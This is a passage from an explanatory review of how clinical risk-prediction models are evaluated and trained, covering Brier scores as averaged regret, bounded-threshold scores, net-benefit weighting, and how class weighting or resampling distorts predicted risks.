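The Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of predicted probabilities, is also an average over thresholds. It is the mean of (y − s)² across patients, where s is a patient's predicted risk and y is the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). Lower scores are better. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains that the score is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when every predicted risk equals the true risk.

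Flores and colleagues use a result from the 1960s to connect the Brier score to regret. With FN for the number of false negatives, regret at threshold t is

R(t) = t × FP/n + (1 − t) × FN/n.

A model that gives a healthy patient a risk of s flags that patient at every threshold t up to s, with a regret of t. Integrating this regret from 0 to s gives s²/2. If the patient has the disease, the model misses the case at every threshold t above s, with a regret of 1 − t, and integrating from s to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2. Both results are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

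Millard and colleagues show the same connection on a graph. A Brier curve plots twice the regret against the threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score. Brier curves belong to a family of graphs called cost curves, which computer scientists developed for much the same purpose as decision curves. The original cost curve, the counterpart of the upper envelope decision curve, uses the best cut-off at each cost ratio, while the Brier curve uses the threshold itself. The area between these two cost curves is the part of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration.

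Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the Brier score should not determine which test doctors use. In one of their examples, a surgeon operating on cancer can also remove nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, but leaving affected ones in place leads to a recurrence, so low thresholds for removal are appropriate. Cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. The example compares two tests, one with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and the other with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the regret formula to these figures.

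| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Average regret, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.1689 | 0.0588 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.0979 | 0.0925 |
| Treat all | 0.80 | 0.1579 | 0.1000 |
| Treat none | 0.20 | 0 | 0.1750 |

The Brier score ranks the specific test above the sensitive one, and ranks treating no one above both the sensitive test and treating everyone. Coding a negative result as a risk of 0 and a positive result as a risk of 1, as in this table, makes the score equal to the error rate, so it has the same fault as accuracy. Coding each result as the risk it implies narrows the gap between the tests, but the specific test still has the better score.

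Assel and colleagues found a similar problem with risk models. A model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), even though its net benefit was higher at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. They do not reject the Brier score altogether, and have used it in the early stages of developing models.

Flores and colleagues attribute these rankings to the range of thresholds being averaged. Half of the weight in the Brier score falls on thresholds above 50%, where an unnecessary intervention is worse than a missed case. No surgeon in the lymph node example would use such a threshold. Flores and colleagues see this as a reason to average over a narrower range rather than to avoid averaging.

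### Limiting the average to plausible thresholds

To average regret between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, Flores and colleagues clip the predicted risks, replacing any risk below a with a and any risk above b with b. With limits of 5% and 20%, risks of 2%, 12% and 60% become 5%, 12% and 20%. Clipping changes no decisions within the range, because a patient with a risk of 60% is above every threshold in it. If z is the clipped risk, the costs between a and b add up to

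- (z² − a²)/2 for a healthy patient, and
- [(1 − z)² − (1 − b)²]/2 for a patient with the disease.

The average regret over the range is the mean of these costs divided by b − a. With a = 5% and b = 20%, a patient with cancer and a predicted risk of 12% contributes 0.448. A patient with cancer and a predicted risk of 2%, whom the model misses at every threshold in the range, contributes 0.875.

Ordinary software can do the calculation. The analyst computes the Brier score of the clipped risks, subtracts the Brier score of the clipped outcomes (a for each healthy patient, b for each patient with the disease), and divides the result by 2(b − a) to get the average regret. The theorem in the main text of Flores and colleagues' paper omits the 2, but the proof includes it. Flores and colleagues call this measure the bounded-threshold Brier score. It is proper but not strictly proper. For example,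 if the upper limit is 20%, a model that reports 30% for a patient whose true risk is 60% scores the same as one that reports 60%.

In the lymph node example, limiting the range puts the sensitive test first and ranks treating everyone above treating no one. Flores and colleagues repeated Assel and colleagues' comparison with a million simulated patients and found that the bounded score ranked the options in almost the same order as net benefit at 5%. But part of their simulation seems to be wrong, because the model labelled as well calibrated has a worse ordinary Brier score (0.17) than the one labelled as underestimating risk (0.15). That should not happen in such a large sample when the two models differ only in calibration. Assel and colleagues' original figures still support the reply, since at all three thresholds the model that overestimated risk had less regret than the one that underestimated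 it.

A bounded average can still mislead people at one end of the range. The specific test has a lower average regret than treating everyone, but treating everyone is better at any threshold below about 11.6%. Surgeons whose thresholds are mostly near 5% would therefore choose the wrong option if they relied on the average.

The bounded-threshold log loss gives more weight to low thresholds by spreading the weight evenly over the log odds of the threshold. The costs for each patient become

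- ln[(1 − a)/(1 − z)] for a healthy patient, and
- ln(b/z) for a patient with the disease,

and the analyst divides their mean by the difference between the log odds of b and a. The ordinary log loss, also called the log score, is the equivalent total for the whole range from 0 to 1.

Flores and colleagues describe an even spread of thresholds as the least structured choice consistent with the limits, but the weights depend on the scale used. In a range from 5% to 20%, thresholds below 10% get 33% of the weight if the spread is even in the threshold, 48% if even in the log odds, and 67% if even in the cost ratio. Some statisticians have proposed bell-shaped or skewed distributions centred on the most plausible threshold. Flores and colleagues reply that experts can give limits more easily than they can say how widely thresholds are spread around a central value. That is a good practical reason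 to ask for limits, but the average also depends on how the thresholds between them are weighted.

### Why averages of net benefit and regret can disagree

Net benefit and regret count the same errors. Every patient with the disease is either a true positive or a false negative, so with a prevalence of P, TP/n = P − FN/n. Substituting this into the formula for net benefit gives

NB(t) = P − FN/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

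= P − [(1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n] / (1 − t)

= P − R(t)/(1 − t).

At a single threshold, P and 1 − t are the same for every model, so the model with the highest net benefit always has the lowest regret. Across thresholds, 1 − t changes, so a difference in regret of 0.01 corresponds to a difference in net benefit of 0.0105 at a threshold of 5% and 0.0125 at 20%. Averaging net benefit therefore gives more weight to high thresholds than averaging regret does.

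Suppose that 72% of patients have a threshold of 5% and 28% have a threshold of 20%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret at 5% | 0.02450 | 0.02035 | B |
| Regret at 20% | 0.04000 | 0.05000 | A |
| Average net benefit | 0.06743 | 0.06708 | A |
| Average regret | 0.02884 | 0.02865 | B |

Both averages use the same patients, errors and thresholds. They differ because a threshold determines only the ratio of harm to benefit. To combine results for people with different thresholds, an analyst also needs to know how much is at stake for each person, and the two averages are based on different assumptions about this.

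Net benefit sets the value of finding a case to 1 for everyone, so the harm of an unnecessary intervention is 0.053 for someone with a 5% threshold and 0.25 for someone with a 20% threshold. Regret sets the sum of this value and harm to 1, so finding a case is worth 0.95 to the first person and 0.80 to the second. Rousson and Zumbrunn's net benefit for the untreated sets the harm to 1, so finding a case is worth 19 to the first person and 4 to the second.

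| Same for everyone | Value of a found case | Harm of an unnecessary intervention | Model B is better if the share with a 5% threshold exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a found case (average net benefit) | 1 | t/(1 − t) | 74% |
| Sum of the two (average regret) | 1 − t | t | 71% |
| Harm of an unnecessary intervention | (1 − t)/t | 1 | 38% |

Average net benefit and average regret rank these models differently only if between 71% and 74% of patients have the 5% threshold. The third assumption, that an unnecessary intervention is equally harmful to everyone, makes a much larger difference. If 72% of patients have the 5% threshold, model B is the better choice when finding a case is worth at least 1.11 times as much to them as to people with a 20% threshold. This ratio is 1 under average net benefit, 1.19 under average regret, and 4.75 under the third assumption.

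### Continuous net benefit

Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, propose a measure in which the analyst chooses these values. In their example, a population has two equally large groups. In the first, a preventive drug does little good and little harm, and the threshold is 10%. In the second, made up of frail patients, the drug can do great good or great harm, and the threshold is 11%. A plain average would count the groups equally, although nearly all of the possible benefit and harm is in the frail group.

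With B(t) for the benefit of treating a true positive and H(t) for the harm of treating a false positive, the continuous net benefit is

∫ ω(t) × [(TP/n)/t − (FP/n)/(1 − t)] dt, where ω(t) = 1 / [1/B(t) + 1/H(t)].

The measure simplifies to the integral of B(t) × NB(t), because the expression in the first pair of square brackets equals NB(t)/t and, since t = H/(H + B), ω(t) equals t × B(t). It therefore weights each threshold's net benefit by the value of finding a case there. When patients have different thresholds for a single intervention, the analyst also multiplies the integrand by f(t), the frequency of each threshold. Setting ω(t) to t(1 − t) ranks models in the same order as the Brier score, and setting it to 1 gives the same order as the log loss.

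The measure can also combine several decisions based on the same prediction. For example, if a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as a statin, the analyst adds half the net benefit at the programme's threshold to the net benefit at the statin's threshold.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested four ways of predicting cardiovascular disease with data from the Framingham Heart Study. They considered thresholds mostly between 5% and 10% for lifestyle advice and closer monitoring. For statins, they considered either a 10% threshold for everyone or thresholds spread around 12%. They reported the results in true positives per 100 people.

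| Policy | Advice and monitoring | Statins, 10% threshold | Statins, varying thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Full model, shown only as high or low risk | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Model with fewer predictors | 7.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Treating anyone with one of four risk markers | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

The full model was at least as good as the others in every column, so a decision curve would have led to the same choice. For advice and monitoring, a plain average of net benefit from 5% to 10% also ranked the policies the same way. These data therefore illustrate the calculation but don't show whether careful weighting improves decisions.

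The weights for advice and monitoring are also hard to justify. After talking to a clinician, the researchers chose an ω that rises along half of a bell curve up to 10%, reasoning that harm increases with the threshold while the benefit of a true positive stays about the same. But if that benefit, B, is constant, ω = t × B only doubles between 5% and 10%, whereas their curve is about 23 times as high at 10% as at 5%. By their formula, a true positive at 5% is then worth about 9% as much as one at 10%. The steep rise may reflect how rarely doctors act at such low risks, but that is a different consideration from benefit and harm.

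In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues set out two assumptions behind the version for patients with different thresholds. The model must perform equally well whatever a patient's threshold, and the threshold must determine the patient's benefit and harm. The second assumption is doubtful because a frail patient, like those in their example, and a healthy one could both have a threshold of 10% but stand to gain or lose very different amounts.

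### When each assumption fits

Flores and colleagues defend average regret with an example of men who value survival equally but disagree about the side effects of prostate treatment. Those side effects are a burden whether or not a man has cancer, so a man who dreads them more gains less from treatment even if he has cancer. His gain, 1 − t, falls as his threshold t rises, whereas average net benefit would give him the same gain as anyone else. The argument depends on the burden being the same for sick and healthy patients and a missed case being equally bad for everyone, as the researchers acknowledge.

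Net benefit's assumption is more plausible when only people without the disease bear the burden. For instance, a man with an aggressive cancer may need a biopsy eventually, so having one now adds little burden. A man's dislike of biopsies therefore matters mainly if he turns out to be healthy. Fixing the harm of an unnecessary intervention makes sense when people differ mainly in how much the intervention would help them. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues fixed this harm for statins because they thought thresholds varied mainly with how well the drugs work in different patients.

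Millard and colleagues, one of whom helped develop Brier curves, consider neither net benefit nor regret a safe default. They compare two osteoporosis drugs, bisphosphonates and teriparatide. Teriparatide is more effective but more expensive, and doctors use it for patients at higher risk of fracture. Averaging net benefit across the two thresholds is justified only if teriparatide's extra effectiveness exactly offsets its extra cost. They also compare lifestyle advice alone with lifestyle advice plus a statin. Under their assumptions, averaging regret would be justified only if the statin prevented no further disease.

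In prostate screening, older men tend to have fewer years of life to gain and a higher risk of complications, so benefit falls and harm rises as the threshold increases. Regret fits this pattern better than net benefit does, but it also requires benefit to fall by exactly as much as harm rises. Millard and colleagues recommend working out the benefits and harms for the particular decision instead.

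Researchers who write about decision curves generally avoid averaging. Assel and colleagues argue that a range of results is more complicated than a single number only if the ranking changes within the range. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues partly agree. They would never replace a decision curve with their measure, but they think a number helps when, for example, a hospital must judge whether a complex model improves enough on a simple one to be worth the trouble.

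It makes sense to avoid averaging across thresholds when each patient can have the model that suits their own. If 72% of patients have a 5% threshold and 28% have a 20% threshold, using model B for the first group and model A for the second gives an average net benefit of 0.0706, compared with 0.0674 for model A alone. A hospital that can buy only one model has to weigh one group against the other. It should state what share of patients it thinks have each threshold and check whether the same model is better under all three assumptions about benefit and harm. Model A is better under all three if fewer than 38% of patients have the 5% threshold, and model B is if more than 74% do. For shares in between, the hospital needs to find out whether its patients differ mainly in how much they would gain from the intervention or in how much they would mind having it.

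## Models trained with a built-in cost ratio

The methods described so far apply a cost ratio to a finished model, but developers often apply one earlier, during training, by penalizing missed cases more than false positives. They do this mostly for rare diseases, where a model that labels every patient healthy is highly accurate but detects no cases. This changes what the model's scores mean, and a doctor who reads a score as the patient's risk of disease may act on a cost ratio that nobody chose.

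### Where the cost ratio enters

Training adjusts a model to minimize a penalty, called the loss, over the training patients. The standard loss for predicting risks is the log loss. With class weighting, the developer multiplies the loss for each patient with the disease by a number w, so an error on a sick patient counts w times as much as the same error on a healthy one.

Resampling has a similar effect but changes the data. Random oversampling duplicates patients with the disease, and random undersampling discards patients without it. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial patients whose values lie between those of two similar patients with the disease. Developers usually resample until both groups are the same size. If the prevalence is 10%, this is equivalent to a weight of 9 on patients with the disease, regardless of how harmful people think a missed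 case is.

Some developers use an asymmetric loss function, which penalizes one kind of error more heavily than the other. Others use focal loss, which became popular in image recognition. It reduces the penalty for patients whom the model already classifies confidently and correctly, so difficult patients have the most influence on training. Focal loss also distorts the model's scores, even when it contains no explicit cost ratio.

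A developer can also train with the ordinary loss and use the cost ratio only during tuning, when choosing among candidate models trained with different settings or stopped at different times. The developer keeps the model that does best on a weighted metric, such as net benefit at one threshold.

Choosing a cut-off after training leaves the model's scores unchanged, so a hospital can move the cut-off from 20% to 10%, and two doctors can use different cut-offs for the same patient. Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues (2021) note in *Tailored Bayes* that this approach is optimal if the model gives true probabilities. The case for building a cost ratio into training therefore depends on how far real models' probabilities are from the true ones.

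### What a weight does to an ideal model

Consider a group of patients with identical features, a share p of whom have the disease, and suppose the model gives them all the score s. With a weight of w on patients with the disease, the average log loss in the group is

−w × p × ln(s) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − s).

This is lowest where w × p/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), which rearranges to

s/(1 − s) = w × p/(1 − p).

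A model flexible enough to reach this minimum for every group of patients therefore multiplies each patient's odds by w. Weighting the squared error instead of the log loss gives the same result.

Suppose w is 9, so the model multiplies the true odds by 9. A true risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, which become 1, so the model shows 50%. A true risk of 2% appears as 15.5%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Now suppose a doctor reads these scores as risks and intervenes at 20% or above, which means odds of at least 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 9 gives true odds of 0.028, so the doctor is intervening at a true risk of about 2.7%.

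| Threshold applied to the score | True risk at that point | Cost ratio the doctor holds | Cost ratio the doctor acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 19 | 171 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 9 | 81 |
| 20% | 2.7% | 4 | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 1 | 9 |

Developers usually intend people to use a weighted model as in the last row, with a cut-off of 50%. It then makes the same decisions as an unweighted model with a cut-off of 10%. Problems arise when a doctor also applies a threshold based on their own cost ratio, because that ratio is multiplied by the one the developer built in.

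In the earlier invented example of miscalibration, 1,000 patients had true risks of 3%, 9% or 26%. A model trained with a weight of 9 would report these risks as 22%, 47% and 76%. A doctor with a threshold of 20% would treat all the patients, for a net benefit of −0.125. With accurate risks, the same doctor would treat only the highest-risk group, for a net benefit of 0.015.

Anyone who knows w can reverse the shift by dividing the odds by it:

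p = s / [s + w × (1 − s)].

A score of 50% then goes back to 10%. A doctor could instead leave the scores alone and convert a 20% threshold to 69% on the weighted scale.

Focal loss has no such simple correction. With its usual exponent of 2, an ideal model scores patients with a true risk of 2.4% at 20%, and patients with a true risk of 9.4% at 30%. The scores overstate the odds about tenfold in the first case and fourfold in the second, so dividing the odds by a single number cannot recover both true risks.

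### Studies of resampling and calibration

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) drew medical statisticians' attention to the problem with *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used logistic regression to predict ovarian cancer from age and two tumour features in 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour, which was malignant in 20% of them. They trained models on the original data and on data balanced by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, then tested every model on 674 women whose data they had not resampled.

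The AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 with or without balancing the data. With a cut-off of 50%, the model trained without balancing found only about 30% of the cancers, the sort of result that leads developers to resample. But lowering its cut-off to the prevalence, 19.2%, worked as well as balancing the data, and both approaches gave sensitivities between 69% and 75% and specificities between 74% and 78%. The balanced models strongly overestimated risk, and their net benefit was negative at thresholds of 30% or higher.

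The odds formula can also be tested on these data. The training set contained 518 cancers and 2,177 benign tumours, so balancing it should multiply the predicted odds of cancer by 4.2. The calibration intercept, which is the amount that must be added to a model's log odds to correct them on average, should then be −ln(4.2), or −1.44. The observed intercepts ranged from −1.32 with SMOTE to −1.50 with undersampling.

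Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations in which 30%, 10% or 1% of patients had the disease. Balancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it, especially with rare diseases and many predictors. In the hardest scenario, undersampling left about 25 patients with the disease and 25 without to estimate the effects of 24 predictors. Refitting the intercept on the original data removed the average error in predicted risk in nearly every scenario, but it could not correct high predictions that were too high and low predictions that were too low, which occurred mainly with SMOTE.

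Later studies extended this work to machine learning. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the technique, reports that in simulations published by Carriero and colleagues in 2025, models trained without balancing were at least as well calibrated as balanced models in every scenario, and recalibration could not always correct the balanced models. The review also describes a 2024 study of 1,566 models built on four health databases, in which random resampling generally did not raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks.

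In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical problems, using data on more than 600,000 patients. All three ways of balancing the data left the AUC about the same or slightly lower, and typically raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. The table compares the calibration intercepts of four of their models with the values the odds formula predicts from the prevalence. XGBoost is a program for gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

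| Outcome and model | Predicted | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

The formula works well for logistic regression and for undersampling. It fails badly for the intensive care model after oversampling, probably because a flexible model with many inputs can single out the duplicated patients and raise the scores of people who closely resemble them, while hardly changing anyone else's. A gradient boosting model for sepsis with only three inputs could not do this, and its intercepts matched the formula almost exactly. The standard correction would make the oversampled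 intensive care model worse. Dividing its odds by 20.7, the ratio of survivors to deaths, would change its intercept from −0.91 to +2.12, and the model would then underestimate the odds of death about eightfold.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, is less critical of SMOTE. It found that SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed risks by only 0.009, and it argues that better discrimination typically made up for this. Undersampling did much worse, raising the gap from 0.008 to 0.395 in a dataset with 70 healthy cases for each positive one. The paper attributes this largely to the small training sets that undersampling leaves, but the odds shift alone could account for much of it. Balancing that dataset multiplies the odds by 70, so a true risk of 1.4%, the average there, would appear as about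 50%, and a true risk of 0.7% as about 33%. The paper also found that the odds correction repairs undersampling, which supports this explanation.

The odds correction did not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes both how common sick patients are and which features they appear to have. Recalibrating the scores against real outcomes reduced the gap by up to 66% and lowered the AUC by only 0.002. A developer who has resampled should therefore recalibrate against outcomes rather than rely on the odds correction. Recalibration cannot restore the information that undersampling discards, which may be why Carriero and colleagues were less optimistic about it.

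Andersen and colleagues did find one case where resampling improved discrimination. In a dataset of 3.7 million measurements on low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91. Average calibration worsened, however, and another ranking measure, which focuses on the patients a model flags, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. They tested resampling only to equal group sizes, and a milder correction might do less damage.

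### The case for ordinary training and recalibration

If a model's risk estimates are accurate, each doctor can apply their own threshold, and training needs no cost ratio. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) provide evidence for this approach in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They compared ordinary training followed by adjusting the cut-offs with methods that penalise a model during training for poor performance in its worst-served patient group. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they advised against the second approach because it typically did not improve performance or net benefit over the first. Flores and colleagues add that the experiments confirmed a theoretical result: finding the best cut-off for a miscalibrated model amounts to recalibrating it and then using the doctor's own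 threshold.

Pfohl and colleagues tested training methods meant to make models fairer, not to build in the harm of a missed case, so their study is indirect evidence about class weights. Their conclusion also depends on doctors being free to choose the cut-off and on recorded outcomes being equally reliable in every group. If hospitals miss more diagnoses in one group than in another, recalibrating to the recorded outcomes reproduces that error.

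### The breast cancer experiment

Flores and colleagues' own experiment seems to point the other way. They compared four models on a public dataset of women who had mammograms: two logistic regression models, one with breast density as a predictor and one without, and two XGBoost models. They modified one XGBoost model to use an internal threshold of 2%, but give no details of how the threshold entered training. The bounded-threshold scores in the last two rows cover thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the range of published cut-offs for offering tamoxifen. Lower is better on every measure except the AUC.

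| Measure | Logistic, without density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Bounded log loss | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |
| Bounded Brier score | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

The modified model is clearly the worst by the ordinary Brier score and log loss but clearly the best within the range. Flores and colleagues report that it keeps its lead when the limits of the range change moderately. They conclude, correctly, that evaluating models over a bounded range can change which one a developer should choose. The experiment may also support building a threshold into training, but that depends on why the other three models tie.

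Three models with different AUCs should not get identical scores over a range if they make different decisions within it. They would tie if they all put practically every woman on the same side of the range, because clipping would then give every woman the same risk. The other figures suggest that they put nearly everyone below it. The Brier scores imply that about 2.6% of the women had cancer. All three models did worse than simply giving every woman a risk of 2.6%, which would result in a log loss of about 0.12. Their scores almost exactly match the 0.156 that would result from giving every woman a risk of 0.3%.

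If so, following any of the three models means treating no one at any threshold in the range. The formula for the bounded log loss gives about 0.0156 for that policy, close to the reported 0.0153. (The published bounded scores appear to be totals over the range, not averages.) Treating every woman would score about 0.0134, which is better than the three ordinary models and requires no model. The switch from treating no one to treating everyone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the modified model's advantage on the bounded log loss and about half on the bounded Brier score.

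The modified model may have been trained with a weight of 49 on women with cancer, which is the cost ratio at a 2% threshold. That weight turns a risk of 0.3% into 13%. If every woman had a score of 13%, the log loss would be about 0.19 and the Brier score about 0.036, not far from the reported 0.193 and 0.0415. If so, the ordinary models' risks were about nine times too low, the weight made them about five times too high, and most women moved from below the range to above it.

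Recalibration could explain much of the gain, perhaps all of it. Multiplying the ordinary models' odds by nine would bring their average risk to 2.6%, inside the range, where their ability to rank women would start to affect their bounded scores. Both logistic models rank women slightly better overall than the modified XGBoost model does. But the modified model has a higher AUC than ordinary XGBoost (0.591 against 0.574), and recalibration could not have produced that difference. Settling the question would require recalibrating all four models on one set of women and comparing their bounded scores on another. This would be easy to do, because Flores and colleagues' software already separates miscalibration from discrimination in the ordinary log loss.

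### Training for a particular threshold

A better argument for using costs in training is that some models are too simple to be accurate at every level of risk. Logistic regression, for example, assumes that each extra affected lymph node multiplies the odds of death by the same factor. If the true effect is larger among patients at low risk, no single factor fits everyone. A developer who knows the relevant threshold can choose costs that make the model fit well near it, even if it fits worse elsewhere. Recalibration would not correct the misfit, because the model ranks some patients in the wrong order.

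Karapanagiotis and colleagues do this in two stages. They first estimate each training patient's risk p̂ with an ordinary model or an existing score. They then retrain, giving each patient the weight

exp[−λ × (p̂ − t)²],

where t is the threshold and λ controls how quickly the weight falls away from it. They choose λ by testing on held-out data, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary model. A sick and a healthy patient with the same estimated risk get the same weight, so this method does not multiply the odds as class weighting does.

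Tailored models, which are trained with a built-in cost ratio, were first tested on predicting death within ten years of a breast cancer diagnosis, with 4,718 patients for training and 3,810 for testing. Doctors at a Cambridge hospital discuss chemotherapy when it would improve ten-year survival by 3 to 5 percentage points. If chemotherapy cuts the risk of death by 22%, those improvements correspond to risk thresholds between 14% and 23%. The tailored models beat ordinary logistic regression at most thresholds. The largest gain, at a threshold of 15%, was equivalent to 3.6 more true positives per 1,000 patients. The number of affected lymph nodes had a much stronger effect in the tailored model than in the ordinary one. In a second test, on heart valve surgery, tailoring beat ordinary training at a threshold of 10% but not at 20%.

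In simulations where the researchers mislabelled some high-risk patients as healthy, the tailored models still did nearly as well as possible at thresholds below 50%, with up to 15% of the data wrong. Patients far from the threshold have little weight, so errors in their records do less damage.

Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, trained models on net benefit itself. Training adjusts a model in small steps, and a small step usually moves no patient across the threshold, so net benefit stays the same and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the model. They replaced the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth curve and made the curve steeper as training went on. They started from a model trained in the ordinary way because patients far from the threshold still provide very little guidance.

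In data from 3,781 people in the Framingham Heart Study, the method did not improve net benefit at thresholds around 5%, 10% or 20%. The method was also tested on 44 general datasets, where each model's score was the share of the highest possible net benefit that it achieved.

| Type of model | Ordinary training | Training on smoothed net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.567 | 0.577 |
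| Generalised additive model (a curved effect for each input) | 0.592 | 0.563 |
| XGBoost | 0.675 | 0.672 to 0.674 |

These averages leave out the cases where both logistic models had almost no net benefit or were almost perfect. The gain for logistic regression was just short of statistical significance and disappeared with smaller training sets. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost, with ordinary training, gained about eleven times as much. Logistic regression benefited most on the datasets where XGBoost had the largest lead over it, as expected if the method compensates for a model that is too simple. Recalibrating the ordinary logistic model near the threshold gave about half of the gain or less, so better calibration does not seem to explain all of it.

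Karapanagiotis and colleagues found larger benefits in their simulations, including some over a flexible tree-based model, but the simulated data had the features that tailoring can exploit. The comparison by Gorgels and colleagues covers more datasets and is a better guide to what a developer can expect, although few of the datasets were large medical ones.

### Training when the cost ratio is uncertain

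Developers who don't know their users' cost ratio can train for a whole distribution of thresholds. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, derive training losses in this way. The idea builds on the earlier result that the Brier score and the log loss are both averages of regret over thresholds. Let f(t) be how much weight the developer gives to threshold t. For a group of patients with a true risk of p and a score of s, raising the score slightly changes the average regret at a rate of

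(s − p) × f(s).

This is negative when the score is below the true risk p and positive when it is above, so the best score is always p. An ideal model gives accurate risks whichever distribution the developer chooses. A class weight does not guarantee this, because it changes how much each patient counts instead of which thresholds matter.

The distribution of thresholds, f, affects only how strongly training corrects an error at each level of predicted risk. If f is zero outside a range, training does not correct errors in predictions that stay outside it. A bounded-threshold score is therefore risky as the only training loss, even if it is a good way to evaluate the resulting model. A smooth distribution that peaks in the plausible range avoids this problem.

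Komisarenko and Kull derived losses from several families of distributions, including the Beta family, which has the log loss and the squared error as special cases. In their tests on deep neural networks, Beta losses led to lower misclassification costs than the log loss or focal loss, and also improved accuracy, squared error and AUC. Those three measures do not depend on the chosen costs, so part of the benefit may come from easier training rather than a better match to users' thresholds. Gorgels and colleagues did not test neural networks, so their results do not contradict these. Neither study shows that such losses improve a clinical model in use.

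*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* accounts for costs during recalibration, because it holds that underestimating a patient's risk is often worse than overestimating it. In its cancer example, underestimation is five times as bad, so a prediction of 70% has a cost of 0.1 if the true risk is 60% and 0.5 if it is 80%. Its main method, MetaCal, trains many models on random resamples of the data to get a spread of estimates for each patient. At a cost ratio of 5, it takes the estimate five-sixths of the way up that spread and trains a final model to predict it.

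The result is a cautious upper estimate, which might suit a patient who reads the number without a threshold in mind. But a doctor who applies a threshold to it counts the harm of a missed case twice, once in the threshold and again in the inflated risk. No fixed correction can undo this, because the inflation is largest for the patients whose risk is least certain.

### Choosing a training method and disclosing it

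A model that shows doctors a patient's risk should by default be trained on the original data without weighting, then recalibrated if its predicted risks are inaccurate. Its users have different thresholds, and weighting it for one cost ratio distorts the predicted risks for all of them. Even if every user had the same threshold, choosing a cut-off after training would usually achieve the same result as weighting.

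Building costs into training is worth trying when there is a reason to keep the model simple, such as a score that nurses add up by hand, and nearly all its users have thresholds within a narrow range. It may also help when many records are wrong for patients whose risk is far from that range. Even then, giving extra weight to patients near the threshold is safer than giving it to all patients with the disease. Neural networks sometimes fail to train on a very rare disease unless the data are balanced. Developers can balance the data and recalibrate the model afterwards, but they should check that the result beats an ordinary model over the whole range of thresholds. Comparing it only with an unrecalibrated model, as in the breast cancer experiment, is not enough.

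Outsiders can test for these problems only if they know what the developer did, and many published studies do not report this. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a 2026 paper on deaths after heart surgery, notes that most earlier studies of the subject had few deaths in their data, yet only some state whether they used resampling or class weights. None of the 71 empirical studies covered by *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports a measure of calibration.

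Even researchers who study the problem can have trouble telling which models were trained with class weights. One of Andersen and colleagues' models predicts cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes, and they list a version of it as trained on the original data. Its calibration intercept was −3.30, close to the −3.4 to −3.6 that balancing the two outcome groups would produce. Its Brier score was 0.201, much worse than the score of about 0.03 from predicting the average risk for everyone. One would expect these results if somebody had left balanced class weights on.

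A developer should therefore report the class weights or resampling ratio, the prevalence before and after resampling, and the loss, including the exponent if it is focal loss. Developers who chose between models using a metric at a particular threshold should name both. They should also state whether anyone recalibrated the scores, and on which patients.

Evaluators also need the model's continuous scores. With scores and outcomes for their own patients, they can measure calibration, correct it, and draw decision curves before and after the correction, even if they don't trust the developer's account of the training. If the software shows only a positive or negative result, they cannot recalibrate it, and the cost ratio remains the one the developer chose.

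## Clinical AI with a single operating point

Many devices report only a positive or negative result. The developer has fixed the operating point, the cut-off score that separates positive from negative results, and a doctor with a different cost ratio cannot change it. An evaluator can still assess such a device over a range of decision thresholds, because its sensitivity and specificity, together with the prevalence, determine the cost ratios at which a doctor should act on its results.

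### The useful range

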